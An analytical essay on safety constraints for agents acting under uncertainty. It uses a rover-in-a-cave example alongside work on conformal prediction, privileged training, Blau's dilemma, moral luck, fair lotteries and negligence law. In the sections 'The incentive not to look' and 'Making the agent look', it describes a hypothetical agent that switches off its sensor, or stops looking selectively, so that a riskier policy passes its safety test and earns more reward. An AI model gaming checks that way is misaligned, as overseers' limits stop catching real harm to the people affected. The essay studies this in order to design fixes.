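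These runs used the original limit without a margin, because Zaccaria and colleagues did not assume that they knew κ. In a separate test with l = 3, they lowered the limit in the agent's model in steps from 0.692 to 0.336, which reduced both the true cost and the reward. The formula would be hard to apply here even if κ were known. At κ = 0.5 and l = 10, it gives a limit of about 0.50, which is achievable, but the agent would need a table covering some 50 trillion possible windows, compared with about 800,000 at l = 4.

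### Why the errors do not cancel

Overestimates and underestimates of danger may not cancel over many runs if the agent's choices depend on them. With the worn sensor, the rover believes that the expected cost of entering tunnel A is 2 after a clear reading and 8 after a rocky one, while the correct figures are 4 and 6. Both pairs average 5, so the errors cancel if the rover always takes tunnel A. They don't cancel if it follows its sensor, because it then enters only after clear readings, when it underestimates the danger, and stays out when it overestimates the danger.

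The problem gets worse when the planner has more options. Suppose a cave has ten tunnels, each with a true expected cost of 6, and the planner estimates each one at either 4 or 8 with equal probability, so its estimates are right on average. With a limit of 5 and a single tunnel, the rover would go in half the time. With ten tunnels and independent errors, at least one estimate falls below the limit 99.9% of the time, and the planner has underestimated the danger of every tunnel it considers safe. A better search algorithm would find these mistakes more reliably.

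Correct beliefs don't have this weakness. Situations with a correct expected cost of 4 have a true cost of 4 on average, however the agent uses what it knows to choose among them. In the cave with ten tunnels, an agent with correct beliefs would know that every tunnel costs 6 and would disregard the estimates. The planner therefore needs calibrated estimates, meaning that the tunnels it rates at 4 cost 4 on average. Calibration over all tunnels is still not enough if the planner is overconfident about the ones with high rewards, because it will choose those.

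### A safety margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from a predictor's past errors, without relying on the predictor's own confidence estimates. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a robot that must cross an area full of pedestrians. A neural network predicts where the pedestrians will be over the next three steps. The planner compares the network's last 30 predictions with where the pedestrians went, then draws a circle around each new prediction with a radius large enough to have covered about 95% of those errors.

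The method also adjusts its setting after each prediction. Every miss moves the setting towards a larger circle, and every success moves it back by one nineteenth as much, so the two balance when one prediction in twenty misses. A shield then forbids every position too close to a circle and uses belief supports to track where the robot itself might be. The shield enforces the circles without exception, and the remaining 5% risk is that a pedestrian steps outside them.

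Sheng and colleagues ran the planner on recorded movements of real pedestrians in three places, with three crowd sizes in each and up to 200 people. The robot was supposed to keep a safe distance at least 95% of the time.

| Planner | Time at a safe distance | Settings that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 87.2–94.4% | 0 of 9 |
| Shield without the margin | 93.1–96.9% | 4 of 9 |
| Shield with the margin | 95.1–98.8% | 9 of 9 |

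In the largest crowd, the average trip lengthened from about 40 to 74 seconds, mostly because of the shield itself rather than the margin. In the other two places, trips were at most about a second and a half longer.

The margin also helps with selection, because Sheng and colleagues measure the error over all pedestrians together. When the circles hold, they hold for every pedestrian, so the planner cannot find a gap that exists only because one prediction was optimistic. It can still find such a gap on steps when the circles fail. The guarantee covers the share of safe time averaged over runs, so it permits a run in which the robot walks straight through a group of people if other runs are safe enough. It also assumes that the robot sees where every pedestrian is now, so the margin covers errors about the future but not about the present state, which are the main concern under partial observability.

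### Training with the true state

In a simulator, the training software has access to the true state even when the agent does not. Using this state, called privileged information, in training can bring the agent's belief closer to the one its observations support. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated robots that see only a small camera image. During training, the networks that predict reward and cost and those that estimate the robot's long-run performance also receive the true state. Training also pushes the robot's internal summary of its camera images towards a summary that includes the true state. At deployment, the robot uses only the camera.

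The robots reached almost zero cost on a standard set of safety tasks and earned more reward than a similar method without privileged information. On a second benchmark, Huang and colleagues report a 136% improvement over other ways of using privileged information, though training took 28% longer than without privileged information. The improved summary mattered most, since without that improvement, giving the true state to the other networks helped only slightly.

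Other uses of the true state hurt performance. Two rival methods did worse on some tasks than the version without privileged information, and performance dropped severely when a robot learned by copying a teacher that could see everything. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the gap between what the teacher knows and what the student can observe. In the cave, a teacher that sees the rocks has no reason to take a sensor reading, so a rover that copies it would not learn to take one either.

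The paper also presents a theorem that compares the best value an agent could achieve if it saw the true state with the best it can achieve from its belief. Seeing more can only raise the best achievable value. The paper takes this to show that agents without privileged information underestimate risk, but that doesn't follow, because an agent with a correct belief has a belief cost that is, on average, exactly right for the policy it follows.

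### The incentive not to look

These remedies are meant to bring the agent's belief closer to the correct one, so they don't help when the belief is already correct but uninformed. Suppose the rover can switch off its sensor before it reaches the cave. Its belief that tunnel A is rocky then stays at 0.5, and the expected cost of entering is exactly 5. If the limit is 5, the rover is allowed to take tunnel A every time. Doing so passes the interim test, but the rover wrecks its wheels in 50% of runs, compared with 10% if it had followed its sensor.

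The held, supported and correct beliefs are all 0.5 here, and the belief is perfectly calibrated, since half of the tunnels are rocky. "Always A" fails the interim test with the sensor on but passes with it off, even though the rover drives into the same tunnels and suffers the same damage.

The rover also earns more this way. With the earlier rewards of 12 for tunnel A and 4 for tunnel B, the best policy under the interim standard depends on the limit as follows.

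| Interim limit | Best reward, sensor on | Best reward, sensor off | Value of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 to just under 5 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| 5 to just under 8 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| 8 or more | 12 | 12 | 0 |

A planner that maximises reward can therefore gain reward by switching off the sensor whenever the limit permits entering an average tunnel but not one that looks dangerous. The counterexample that Ho and colleagues use to argue for the interim standard is similar. The agent there takes the detour for a reward of 10, but if it could approach the tunnels without taking a reading, it could enter tunnel A at an expected cost of exactly 5 for a reward of 12.

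The rover never gains by switching off its sensor under the other two standards. If the limit applies only from the starting belief, the rover can leave the sensor on, ignore the readings, and have the same average cost as with it off. If the limit applies to every possible run, a policy that meets it with the sensor off also meets it with the sensor on.

### Information with a negative value

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found this effect in chance-constrained programming, a method for optimising a plan under limits on the probability of failure. In Blau's example, sample information, which leaves some uncertainty, has a negative expected value, and perfect information has an even lower one. This is a dilemma because free information never has a negative expected value in ordinary decision theory, since a decision-maker can always ignore it.

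The cave example can reproduce Blau's ordering if the limit is a 50% probability of damage given the rover's observations, and the sensor detects 60% of rocky tunnels and never reports a clear one as rocky.

| Information | Runs through tunnel A | Runs with damage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 12 |
| One reading | 70% | 20% | 9.6 |
| Perfect | 50% | 0% | 8 |

The reading is "worth" −2.4 and perfect information −4, although each step down the table prevents a lot of damage. Once the probability of damage is within the limit, the planner gets no credit for reducing it further, but the lost reward still counts in full.

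The replies to Blau ran for more than a decade. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* objected that Blau moves from the example to broad claims about statistics without developing them in detail. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, extended the criticism to the whole method. They compared it with models in which the planner can make corrections later, at a cost, and argued that two problems can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent. Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, answered that their critics had analysed an artificial example incorrectly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called this a side issue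 that did not affect their conclusions.

*Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (Jagannathan, 1985) takes a Bayesian approach to problems in which the planner can observe a sample before deciding. In one version of the problem, it adds a utility function that measures reward and harm on a single scale, and information then never has negative value. But *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* points out that this version is not equivalent to the original, so it does not refute examples like Blau's. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) uses one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show that the value of information remains hard to explain within chance-constrained programming.

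The critics' arithmetic is right, as the cave example shows. But the effect shows only that reward under a fixed limit is a poor measure of what the information is worth, not that information is bad for anyone.

### Making the agent look

A designer could follow the utility approach by replacing the limit with a penalty on expected harm. At a penalty of 1.2 per unit of harm, the rover's best score is 6.0 with the sensor off and 6.8 with it on. At 0.8, the sensor makes no difference. Free information can never lower the best score, because the rover can ignore it. But a penalty doesn't cap the risk, and at 0.8 the rover still drives into tunnels that are probably rocky. The penalty also has to grow with the amount of harm. If it depended only on whether a violation occurs, an agent already certain to commit one would have no reason to limit the damage.

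Going back to a limit computed from the starting belief also removes the incentive to switch off the sensor, but it again allows the rover to enter after a rocky reading.

A more direct fix is a duty to observe, similar to the legal duty to make reasonable inquiries. The rover would have to take any available reading before it enters a tunnel that might be rocky. With the sensor always on, "always A" fails the interim test again, and the best remaining policy is to follow the sensor.

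Sensing can have its own cost, though, as it does for the mining robot, and no agent can keep checking forever. A workable duty to look would require another observation only when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its cost. In the cave, the rover would clearly have to take the first reading, because acting on it reduces the average cost from 5 to 1.

The agent may also choose when to stop looking. Suppose the rover takes a second reading whenever the first one is rocky. If the second is clear, the two cancel out, the belief returns to 0.5, and the rover may enter tunnel A under a limit of 5. Out of 100 caves, this adds 16 trips through tunnel A and 8 damaged rovers, so damage rises from 10% of runs to 18%. The rover looks more often than before and its beliefs are all correct, but it takes a second reading only when the result could make entry permissible. The duty would therefore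 have to fix the number of readings in advance, or at least the rule for when to stop. It would also have to cover earlier choices, since a rover can avoid a reading by approaching from an angle where its sensor can't see the tunnel, and a designer can avoid one by not installing the sensor.

Operators can avoid most of these rules by keeping the interim limit and adding a second limit, calculated from the starting belief and set at the level a rover can achieve by using its sensor well. In the cave, that level is a 10% probability of damage over the whole run. The interim limit of 5 keeps the rover out after a rocky reading. The 10% limit rules out switching off the sensor, which leads to damage in 50% of runs, and taking a selective second reading, which leads to damage in 18%. Operators don't have to specify when the rover must look, but they do have to know how accurate the sensor is.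 If it has worn down to 60% accuracy without their noticing, a rover that appears to meet both limits will still damage its wheels in 20% of runs.

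## Evidence, outcomes and fairness in ethics and decision theory

People, like rovers, can use their evidence well and still cause harm. Philosophers disagree about whether the right act depends on what people believe, on what their evidence supports or on how things actually are. For the rover, these correspond to the held belief, the supported belief and the true state.

### A doctor, three drugs and ten miners

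Much of the argument relies on a case from Frank Jackson's 1991 paper *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*. A doctor, Jill, can give her patient John one of three drugs. One is safe but not ideal. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. Feldman's 2006 paper *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* adds illustrative values.

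| Jill's choice | If drug 1 is the cure | If drug 2 is the cure | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug 2 | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Safe drug | +75 | +75 | +75 |
| No treatment | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Most people think that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, even though she knows that either drug 1 or drug 2 would do better. Her case differs from the rover's, because a rover that cautiously takes tunnel B may later turn out to have made the best choice.

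Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, describes a similar case with lives at stake. Ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and the water is rising. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing gate 2 does the reverse. Closing gate 3 saves nine wherever they are. *The miners paradox* reproduces a version from Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) in which the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, and one miner drowns if they block neither.

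Closing gate 1 or gate 2 saves five people on average, and closing gate 3 saves nine. Parfit concludes that the rescuers ought to close gate 3, although this is certain not to be the best act in fact. They therefore shouldn't choose whichever act is most likely to be best, because that rule would exclude gate 3. If only the number of lives matters, closing gate 1 becomes the right choice when the probability that the men are in shaft A rises above 90%.

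### Belief, evidence or fact

In the original case, the belief and evidence accounts give the same answer because Jill's beliefs match her evidence. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of philosopher Michael Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* describes a variant in which all three accounts give different answers, because drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be, and the available evidence favours C.

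| What rightness depends on | Drug Jill ought to prescribe | Equivalent for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief | B | Held belief |
| Her evidence | C | Supported belief |
| The facts | A | True state |

The moral philosopher W. D. Ross first held that obligations depend on the facts and later that they depend on the agent's beliefs. One of his reasons was that people can't know whether an act will succeed but can know what they believe. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, rejects both positions. If obligations depended on belief, any act, however vile, would be right once the agent believed it suitable, and someone unsure what to do would have no reason to investigate. Similarly, the rover with the programming error would be justified in entering the tunnel simply because it was overconfident.

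On Zimmerman's own account, people ought to do what gives them the best prospect, given the evidence available to them. This can differ from doing what is most likely to be best, as it does in Jackson's case. Zimmerman does not decide in this paper whether to weigh risks by expected value or by some more cautious rule, though Zimmerman (2006) defends a refined version of expected value. A safety designer faces the same choice between limiting the average cost over all cases and limiting the average over the worst ones.

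The account also depends on which evidence counts as available. The review calls the lack of a definition of available evidence a serious drawback, and Zimmerman admits having little to say about it. Zimmerman does accept that people can be obliged to gather evidence. A driver who should have checked for roadworks did wrong by not checking, but must still choose a route on the evidence available now. Similarly, a rover that switched off its sensor would have committed a violation by doing so, whatever it later does at the tunnel.

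Those who think the facts alone determine whether an act is wrong can treat blame as a separate question. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, imagines a woman who can turn on a light to help someone look for a wallet. Unknown to her, the switch also sets off a bomb that will kill twenty people. On the fact-based account, flipping it is wrong but blameless, like taking someone else's jacket by mistake because it looks identical to your own. Graham also accepts the odder consequence that the woman would deserve blame for leaving the switch alone, because as far as she knows she would be refusing to help when helping would be no burden to her.

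Zimmerman thinks that Jackson's case defeats this reply. In his view, Jill ought to choose the safe drug, so her choice is not a wrong that needs an excuse, and gambling on one of the other drugs would be wrong even if John happened to be cured. A defender of the fact-based account can answer that wrongs vary in seriousness, and that a conscientious doctor would knowingly commit the small wrong of giving an imperfect drug to avoid a high risk of killing her patient.

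Another objection to the fact-based account is that facts cannot guide someone who doesn't know them. Graham responds that a person can combine a theory about the facts with a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Someone who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well can still choose the option with the best prospect of pleasure. Constrained POMDPs have a similar structure, in which the cost depends on the true state and the expectation accounts for the agent's uncertainty about that state. A defender of the fact-based account can therefore use an expected-cost limit to guide a rover and still say that the rover did wrong whenever it hit rocks.

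Feldman questions whether expected value is easier to use than the facts. Doctors in the United States can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, so with different doses and combinations Jill has millions of options. Each has thousands of possible outcomes, and she would need a value and a probability for every one. A constrained POMDP avoids this problem by giving the agent a list of states and costs, though the designer still has to write the list.

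Parfit treats "right given the evidence" and "right given the facts" as two legitimate senses of "right", and thinks people should aim for the first. Zimmerman and Graham both object that a person who asks what to do is asking only one question. Safety designers don't have to settle how people should use the word, but they must decide which calculation the limit applies to. Jackson's own answer combines two of the accounts. It uses the probabilities the agent actually holds but ranks outcomes by their real value, according to *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018). The cost of the rover's action under its held belief has the same form. Jackson's argument for using the agent's own probabilities is that "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time".

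### What the other party is entitled to

The accounts also disagree about what people can demand of each other. In Zimmerman's example, someone promises to return a borrowed book by Friday and sends it with the courier who seems best on the available evidence, but the courier loses it. Zimmerman thinks the borrower has met the obligation and satisfied the lender's right, though not the lender's interest in getting the book back.

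The reverse can also happen. Suppose a doctor who must reach a patient quickly can take a route that is certain to take 30 minutes, or guess between two others, one taking 25 minutes and the other two hours. At even odds, guessing takes 72.5 minutes on average. The doctor tosses a coin, picks the faster road and arrives five minutes sooner than by the certain route. Zimmerman argues that the patient could still reasonably be angry about the gamble, and that the doctor violated the patient's right not to be exposed to it.

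The second example is more convincing than the first. A borrower who owes $100 does not seem to have paid the debt if the money goes missing on the way, however carefully the borrower sent it. Zimmerman replies that "debt" can refer either to the result the lender should ideally get or to the borrower's obligation, and that only the result requires the money to arrive. An account based on evidence can also require another payment once the borrower learns of the loss, because the evidence has changed. Similarly, a safety agent's duties can continue after a justified accident, such as a duty to stop once it detects the damage.

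### Moral luck

If two people make the same choice on the same evidence and only one of them causes harm, it seems unfair to judge them differently, but people often do. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem, known as moral luck, a central topic in ethics in the 1970s. Heydari Fard describes it as a conflict between the intuition that people deserve moral judgement only for what they control and the intuition that it is sometimes justified to blame them for things they don't fully control.

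In one of Nagel's examples, a parent runs upstairs after remembering that the baby is in the bath with the water running. The parent has done something terrible if the baby has drowned, but has merely been careless if not. Nothing the parent does on the stairs affects which is true. Nagel also describes luck in circumstances, as when someone who would have served a murderous regime happens to have emigrated before it took power.

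Luck in circumstances can affect whether an agent passes when it is judged on a single run. Under "always A", half of all rovers receive a clear reading and enter the tunnel, just as a careful rover would. Their conduct is faultless only because they never received a rocky reading, which they would have ignored. This flaw shows up when the interim standard is applied to the policy, but not when it is applied to one run, even if the overseer can see exactly what the agent believed.

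Williams argued that results can also matter to the person who acted. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a kind of regret that a bystander won't, and Williams thought something would be wrong with a driver who readily dismissed it. This regret doesn't make the driver's decision worse. In another example, a painter modelled on Gauguin abandons his family for his art, and only success could justify the choice. If that is right, nobody can tell whether the painter is justified until after he has left. A limit that depended on results in this way could be used to judge agents afterwards but not to guide their decisions.

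Jackson tries to remove luck by judging a decision on the agent's probabilities. Heydari Fard objects that luck still enters through the agent's desires, which outside influences also affect. She also argues that a decision can be rational and still deserve blame. In her example, someone whose watch has gone missing suspects a colleague because of crime statistics about the colleague's ethnic group. Even a well-supported probability may therefore be a poor reason to put a particular person at risk, and a limit on expected cost does not account for this.

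### Risks that did not come about

A related dispute is whether risks still matter once they have passed. Chong and colleagues keep a plan consistent by adjusting its later limits to account for costs in branches that did not occur. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina argues more generally that past risks may rationally affect later choices.

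Expected utility theory evaluates each branch of a decision separately. People who care about a gamble as a whole may prefer one option for a branch at the start and a different one when they reach it. Critics call this inconsistent and point out that others could exploit it, for example by charging for each change of mind. Machina replies that the change of mind appears only if one discards the branches that did not occur and applies the original preferences to the one that remains. Someone who cares about the whole tree has no reason to do this, because the risk they have already borne can affect their later preferences, just as a meal already eaten affects what someone wants next.

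In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright. If only future possibilities mattered, he would be right, and she would have to keep tossing until he won, at which point Abigail could make the same demand. The mother can sensibly answer that Benjamin has had his chance.

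The economist Peter Hammond took the opposite view, that a choice should depend only on the consequences still open. Someone who agrees with Hammond can explain the mother's answer by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Abigail gets it through favouritism", so the past matters only as part of the outcome. This approach needs a limit on which details count, because if any detail of the past can be part of an outcome, almost any change of mind becomes consistent.

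A rover whose designer sets a fixed penalty for harm has no reason to abandon its plan after a rocky reading, but a rover that reapplies its limit on harm after the reading may have one. Machina's argument answers the charge that keeping to the original plan is irrational, but it concerns one decision-maker's preferences. It doesn't show why a person standing in the rocky tunnel should accept the risk.

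### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The mother's coin toss also raises a question about fairness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Broome describes the theorem as a remarkable link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality.

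Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this gives no weight to a fair chance. Suppose a treat is worth 1 to either child, and there is a third option in which a coin flip determines whether both children get a treat or neither does.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail | Abigail | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Toss for one treat | Abigail | Benjamin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
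| Both or neither | Both | Neither | 50% | 50% | 1 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum ranks all three options equally. Diamond thought society should prefer the toss to giving the treat to Abigail, because the toss gives Benjamin a fair chance. This view is ex-ante egalitarianism, which compares people's prospects before the draw. Ex-post egalitarianism compares what they end up with. By that standard, the first two options are equally good, because one child always goes without, and the third is better, because the children always end up equal.

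Marc Fleurbaey developed a version of the ex-post view in *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010). For each possible outcome, he finds the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual, unequal distribution. He then averages these levels over the outcomes. One way to penalise inequality is to set the equal level to the square of the average square root of well-being. One treat for two children then scores (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)² = 0.25, so the first two options in the table each score 0.25 and "both or neither" scores 0.5.

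This approach can go against what everybody wants. Each child would prefer the toss, worth 0.5 on average, to a certain gain of 0.4, but the approach scores the toss at 0.25 and the certain gain at 0.4. Fleurbaey defends it by arguing that the children prefer the toss because they don't know who will win. The person choosing for them doesn't know who will lose either, but knows that someone will, and that the loser would have preferred the certain gain.

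If the treats are replaced by injuries, the ex-post view ranks a system that harms everybody or nobody above one that always harms one person, even when the expected number of injuries is the same. Safety engineers often have the opposite priority, because a disaster that affects everyone at once may leave nobody able to help. An overseer who cares about both equality and catastrophe risk therefore can't use the average number of injuries to measure either.

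### Frick's vaccines

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that people's prospects matter. Contractualists judge an act by whether one could justify it to each affected person, without adding up benefits across people. In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine.

| Vaccine | Effect on each child | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
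| 1 | Certain survival, with one leg paralysed | 0 |
| 2 | 99.9% chance of full health, 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 |
| 3 | Full health for 999,000 children, certain death for 1,000 known children | 1,000 |

Frick argues that vaccine 2 is permissible because it is in each child's interest, as far as anyone can tell when choosing. Vaccine 3 is not, he argues, because nobody could justify it to the thousand children it is certain to fail. An ex-post critic will reply that vaccine 2 also leads to about a thousand deaths, whether or not anyone knows beforehand which children will die, and that each of those children could have lived with a paralysed leg.

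Frick limits the argument so that it doesn't justify too much. A scheme that chooses people by lottery for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects at the start, if it produced enough cures. But someone must later carry out the experiment on a particular person, who by then can only lose from it. Frick therefore requires each stage of a plan to be justifiable to everyone, given what is known at that stage. This resembles the interim standard, except that it applies to each person rather than to total cost.

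### Fair before and after the draw

Computer scientists study whether one procedure can be fair both before and after a lottery. *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2022) gives two examples of why both matter. If two people want one item, a lottery is the fairest way to assign it. If there are two equally good items, a lottery in which the winner takes both gives each person the same chance but needlessly leaves one with nothing.

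An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. When a lottery chooses the allocation, people compare the average value of the shares ex ante and the actual shares ex post. Exact envy-freeness ex post is often impossible, so researchers use envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the other person's share. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) prove in *Best of Both Worlds* that there is always a lottery that is exactly envy-free ex ante and envy-free up to one good in every outcome.

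Their method adapts a procedure in which people "eat" their favourite remaining goods at the same speed, and the fraction of a good that each person eats becomes their probability of receiving it. Suppose Abigail and Benjamin both prefer chocolate to an apple. Each eats half the chocolate and then half the apple, so each child should get each item with probability one half. Separate draws for the two items would give both to the same child half the time. A single draw that decides who gets the chocolate and gives the other child the apple keeps the same probabilities but ensures that each child gets one item.

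Fairness after the draw does not guarantee fairness before it. If Abigail always got the chocolate, every result would be envy-free up to one good, but Benjamin would be worse off every time. Similarly, a safety rule that limits each person's cost to 5 per run still allows the same person to suffer a cost of 5 in every run.

Stronger guarantees can conflict. Freeman and colleagues show that their two guarantees are not always compatible with ex-ante efficiency, which requires that no other lottery would help someone without hurting anyone. Kavitha, Panchapakesan and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings*, study people for whom a higher-ranked good outweighs all lower-ranked ones together. They find that requiring envy to disappear after the removal of any single item can conflict with a strict form of ex-ante envy-freeness. A weaker ex-ante guarantee is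 still possible, under which each person values their own expected share at no less than 90% of anyone else's.

"Up to one good" can also permit large differences in value. Babaioff and colleagues describe a case with ten people, nine items worth 10 each and ten small items worth about 1 each. A fair split would give one person all the small items and everyone else a large item. The method of Freeman and colleagues gives nobody more than two items, so someone ends up with only about 2 in value. Babaioff and colleagues instead guarantee everyone at least half of their maximin share, which is the most they could secure by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are people and taking the worst bundle. Everyone still gets at least an equal share on average.

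Interim envy-freeness, which Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Kyropoulou studied in 2021, lies between these standards. Each person learns only their own share and, given what they know, must value it at least as much as they expect to value anyone else's. Suppose Abigail receives a pen, while Benjamin and a third child, Clara, draw lots for a watch and a key ring. Abigail values the pen at 5, the watch at 8 and the key ring at 1, and the other two children value all three items equally. Abigail values each of their unknown shares at 4.5 on average, so she envies neither of them until she learns who has the watch.

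### When a lottery cannot help

The setting is hardest when goods arrive one by one and the rule must assign each immediately, without knowing what comes next. Chen and Long (2026), in *Randomized Online Fair Division*, prove that in this setting randomising cannot improve a guarantee that must hold for every possible result. Their proof turns any randomised rule into a deterministic one. Whenever a good arrives, the new rule gives it to the first person on a fixed list who had some chance of receiving it under the old rule. The old rule could also have produced the final result, so that result satisfies the same guarantee.

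Earlier work had shown that no deterministic rule can guarantee any positive fraction of several standard fairness measures in this setting, so no lottery can guarantee one in every outcome either. Chen and Long therefore study two weaker standards. One requires a minimum level of fairness with high probability, like a chance constraint. The other takes the worst level of fairness in each outcome and then averages over outcomes. The order of these steps matters because, if two people enter a fair draw and the winner takes everything, each gets half on average, but in every outcome the worst-off person gets nothing.

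Under these standards, randomising helps on some measures but not all. As the number of people grows, a randomised rule gives everyone at least about 38% of an equal share with a probability close to 1, if each person may count one extra good. No rule can guarantee any positive fraction of envy-freeness up to one good with a probability above 75% for two people, and this limit falls towards 50% for larger groups.

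The proof carries over to an agent that must avoid bad states in every run. At each history, one can replace the agent's random choice with a single action it might have taken. Every run of the new policy could also have occurred under the old one, so the new policy is safe too. The argument does not extend to reaching a goal with probability 1. A robot that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to wait or leave will eventually leave with probability 1, but if the replacement action is always "wait", the robot never leaves.

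### Harm to different people

Fairness arguments support averaging only in some safety problems. If the same owner pays for every damaged rover and receives every reward, good and bad runs balance out for that owner. But suppose someone lives in each cave and gets hurt whenever a rover hits rocks in tunnel A. Under "always A", a resident whose cave gives a rocky reading faces an 80% risk, and the lower risk in other caves doesn't help that resident.

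Frick's argument for vaccine 2 doesn't justify this policy even before the readings, because the residents bear the risk and the owner gets the reward. If the residents also benefited enough, they might all accept the policy at the start. The rover's choice would still need a new justification after a rocky reading, which shows that this particular resident is in much greater danger. A designer can partly account for this by giving each resident a separate cost and limit and applying the limit after every observation. A single limit on total expected harm would allow all of that harm to fall on one resident.

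Hidden states also differ from lotteries because a designer chooses a lottery's probabilities and can exclude unacceptable results. Freeman and colleagues do this by permitting only allocations that are envy-free up to one good. A rover's designer can't remove the rocks from a tunnel, only keep the rover out. Freeman and colleagues distinguish their problem from work in which the randomness comes from nature instead of the allocation rule.

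A belief of 0.5 also doesn't mean that people have an equal chance of being hurt. Suppose tunnel A is rocky in every cave on the north side of a mountain and clear in every cave on the south side, and the rover can't tell which side it is on. Its belief is correct and its average cost is 5, but the northern residents get hurt every time. If there were only enough rovers for half the caves, choosing the caves by lottery would give northern residents a 50% chance of escaping injury. Their prospects would still be worse than those of southern residents, who are safe whether or not a rover comes.

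## Negligence, strict liability and the cost of a justified mistake

If a rover hurts a resident, a court may have to decide whether the operator owes compensation. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes the two main rules. Under negligence, whoever caused the harm pays only if they took less care than the court requires, given what they knew or should have known. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. Courts mostly use negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

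Safety regulation differs from both negligence and strict liability because authorities ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm occurs (Shavell, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, 2012). The table applies all three to a rover that follows "always A" with its sensor on, assuming that entering tunnel A is reasonable after a clear reading but not after a rocky one.

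| Reading and result | Share of runs | Pays under negligence | Pays under strict liability | Breaks a safety regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no damage | 40% | No | No | No |
| Clear, damage | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Rocky, no damage | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Rocky, damage | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Negligence resembles the interim standard because the court judges a choice on the information the defendant had at the time. But the court also counts information the defendant should have had, and it weighs the harm against the cost of preventing it instead of applying a fixed limit. Negligence liability also requires actual harm, so a careless operator whose rover causes none pays no damages.

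Strict liability resembles the ex-post standard because payment depends on the harm that occurs in the true state, so nobody has to reconstruct what the operator believed. However, it makes the operator pay for harm without forbidding it. An operator who expects to pay for every accident will choose the policy with the lowest average total cost, and calculating that average is an ex-ante exercise.

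The rules differ most in the second row, where the rover made a justified mistake. The resident bears the loss under negligence, and the operator bears it under strict liability.

### The Hand formula in the cave

To apply negligence, a court has to decide how much care is enough. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula in United States v. Carroll Towing Co. (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

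B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the resulting loss. If the precaution makes an accident less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in probability.

Using the sensor and heeding it reduces the probability of damage from 50% to 10%, so omitting this precaution is negligent when its burden is below 0.4 × L. The burden includes the reward the rover gives up. Suppose tunnel A earns $12,000, tunnel B earns $4,000 and a reading costs $500. With the sensor, half of all rovers take tunnel B instead of tunnel A, which lowers average earnings by $4,000, so the full burden is $4,500. Omitting the precaution is then negligent if the resident's loss exceeds $11,250. A court that counted only the price of the reading would put the threshold at $1,250.

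The next table adds up lost earnings, the price of the reading and expected harm for each trip.

| Resident's loss from an accident | Always A, sensor off | Follow the sensor | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,500 | $8,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $6,500 | $8,000 |
| $40,000 | $20,000 | $8,500 | $8,000 |

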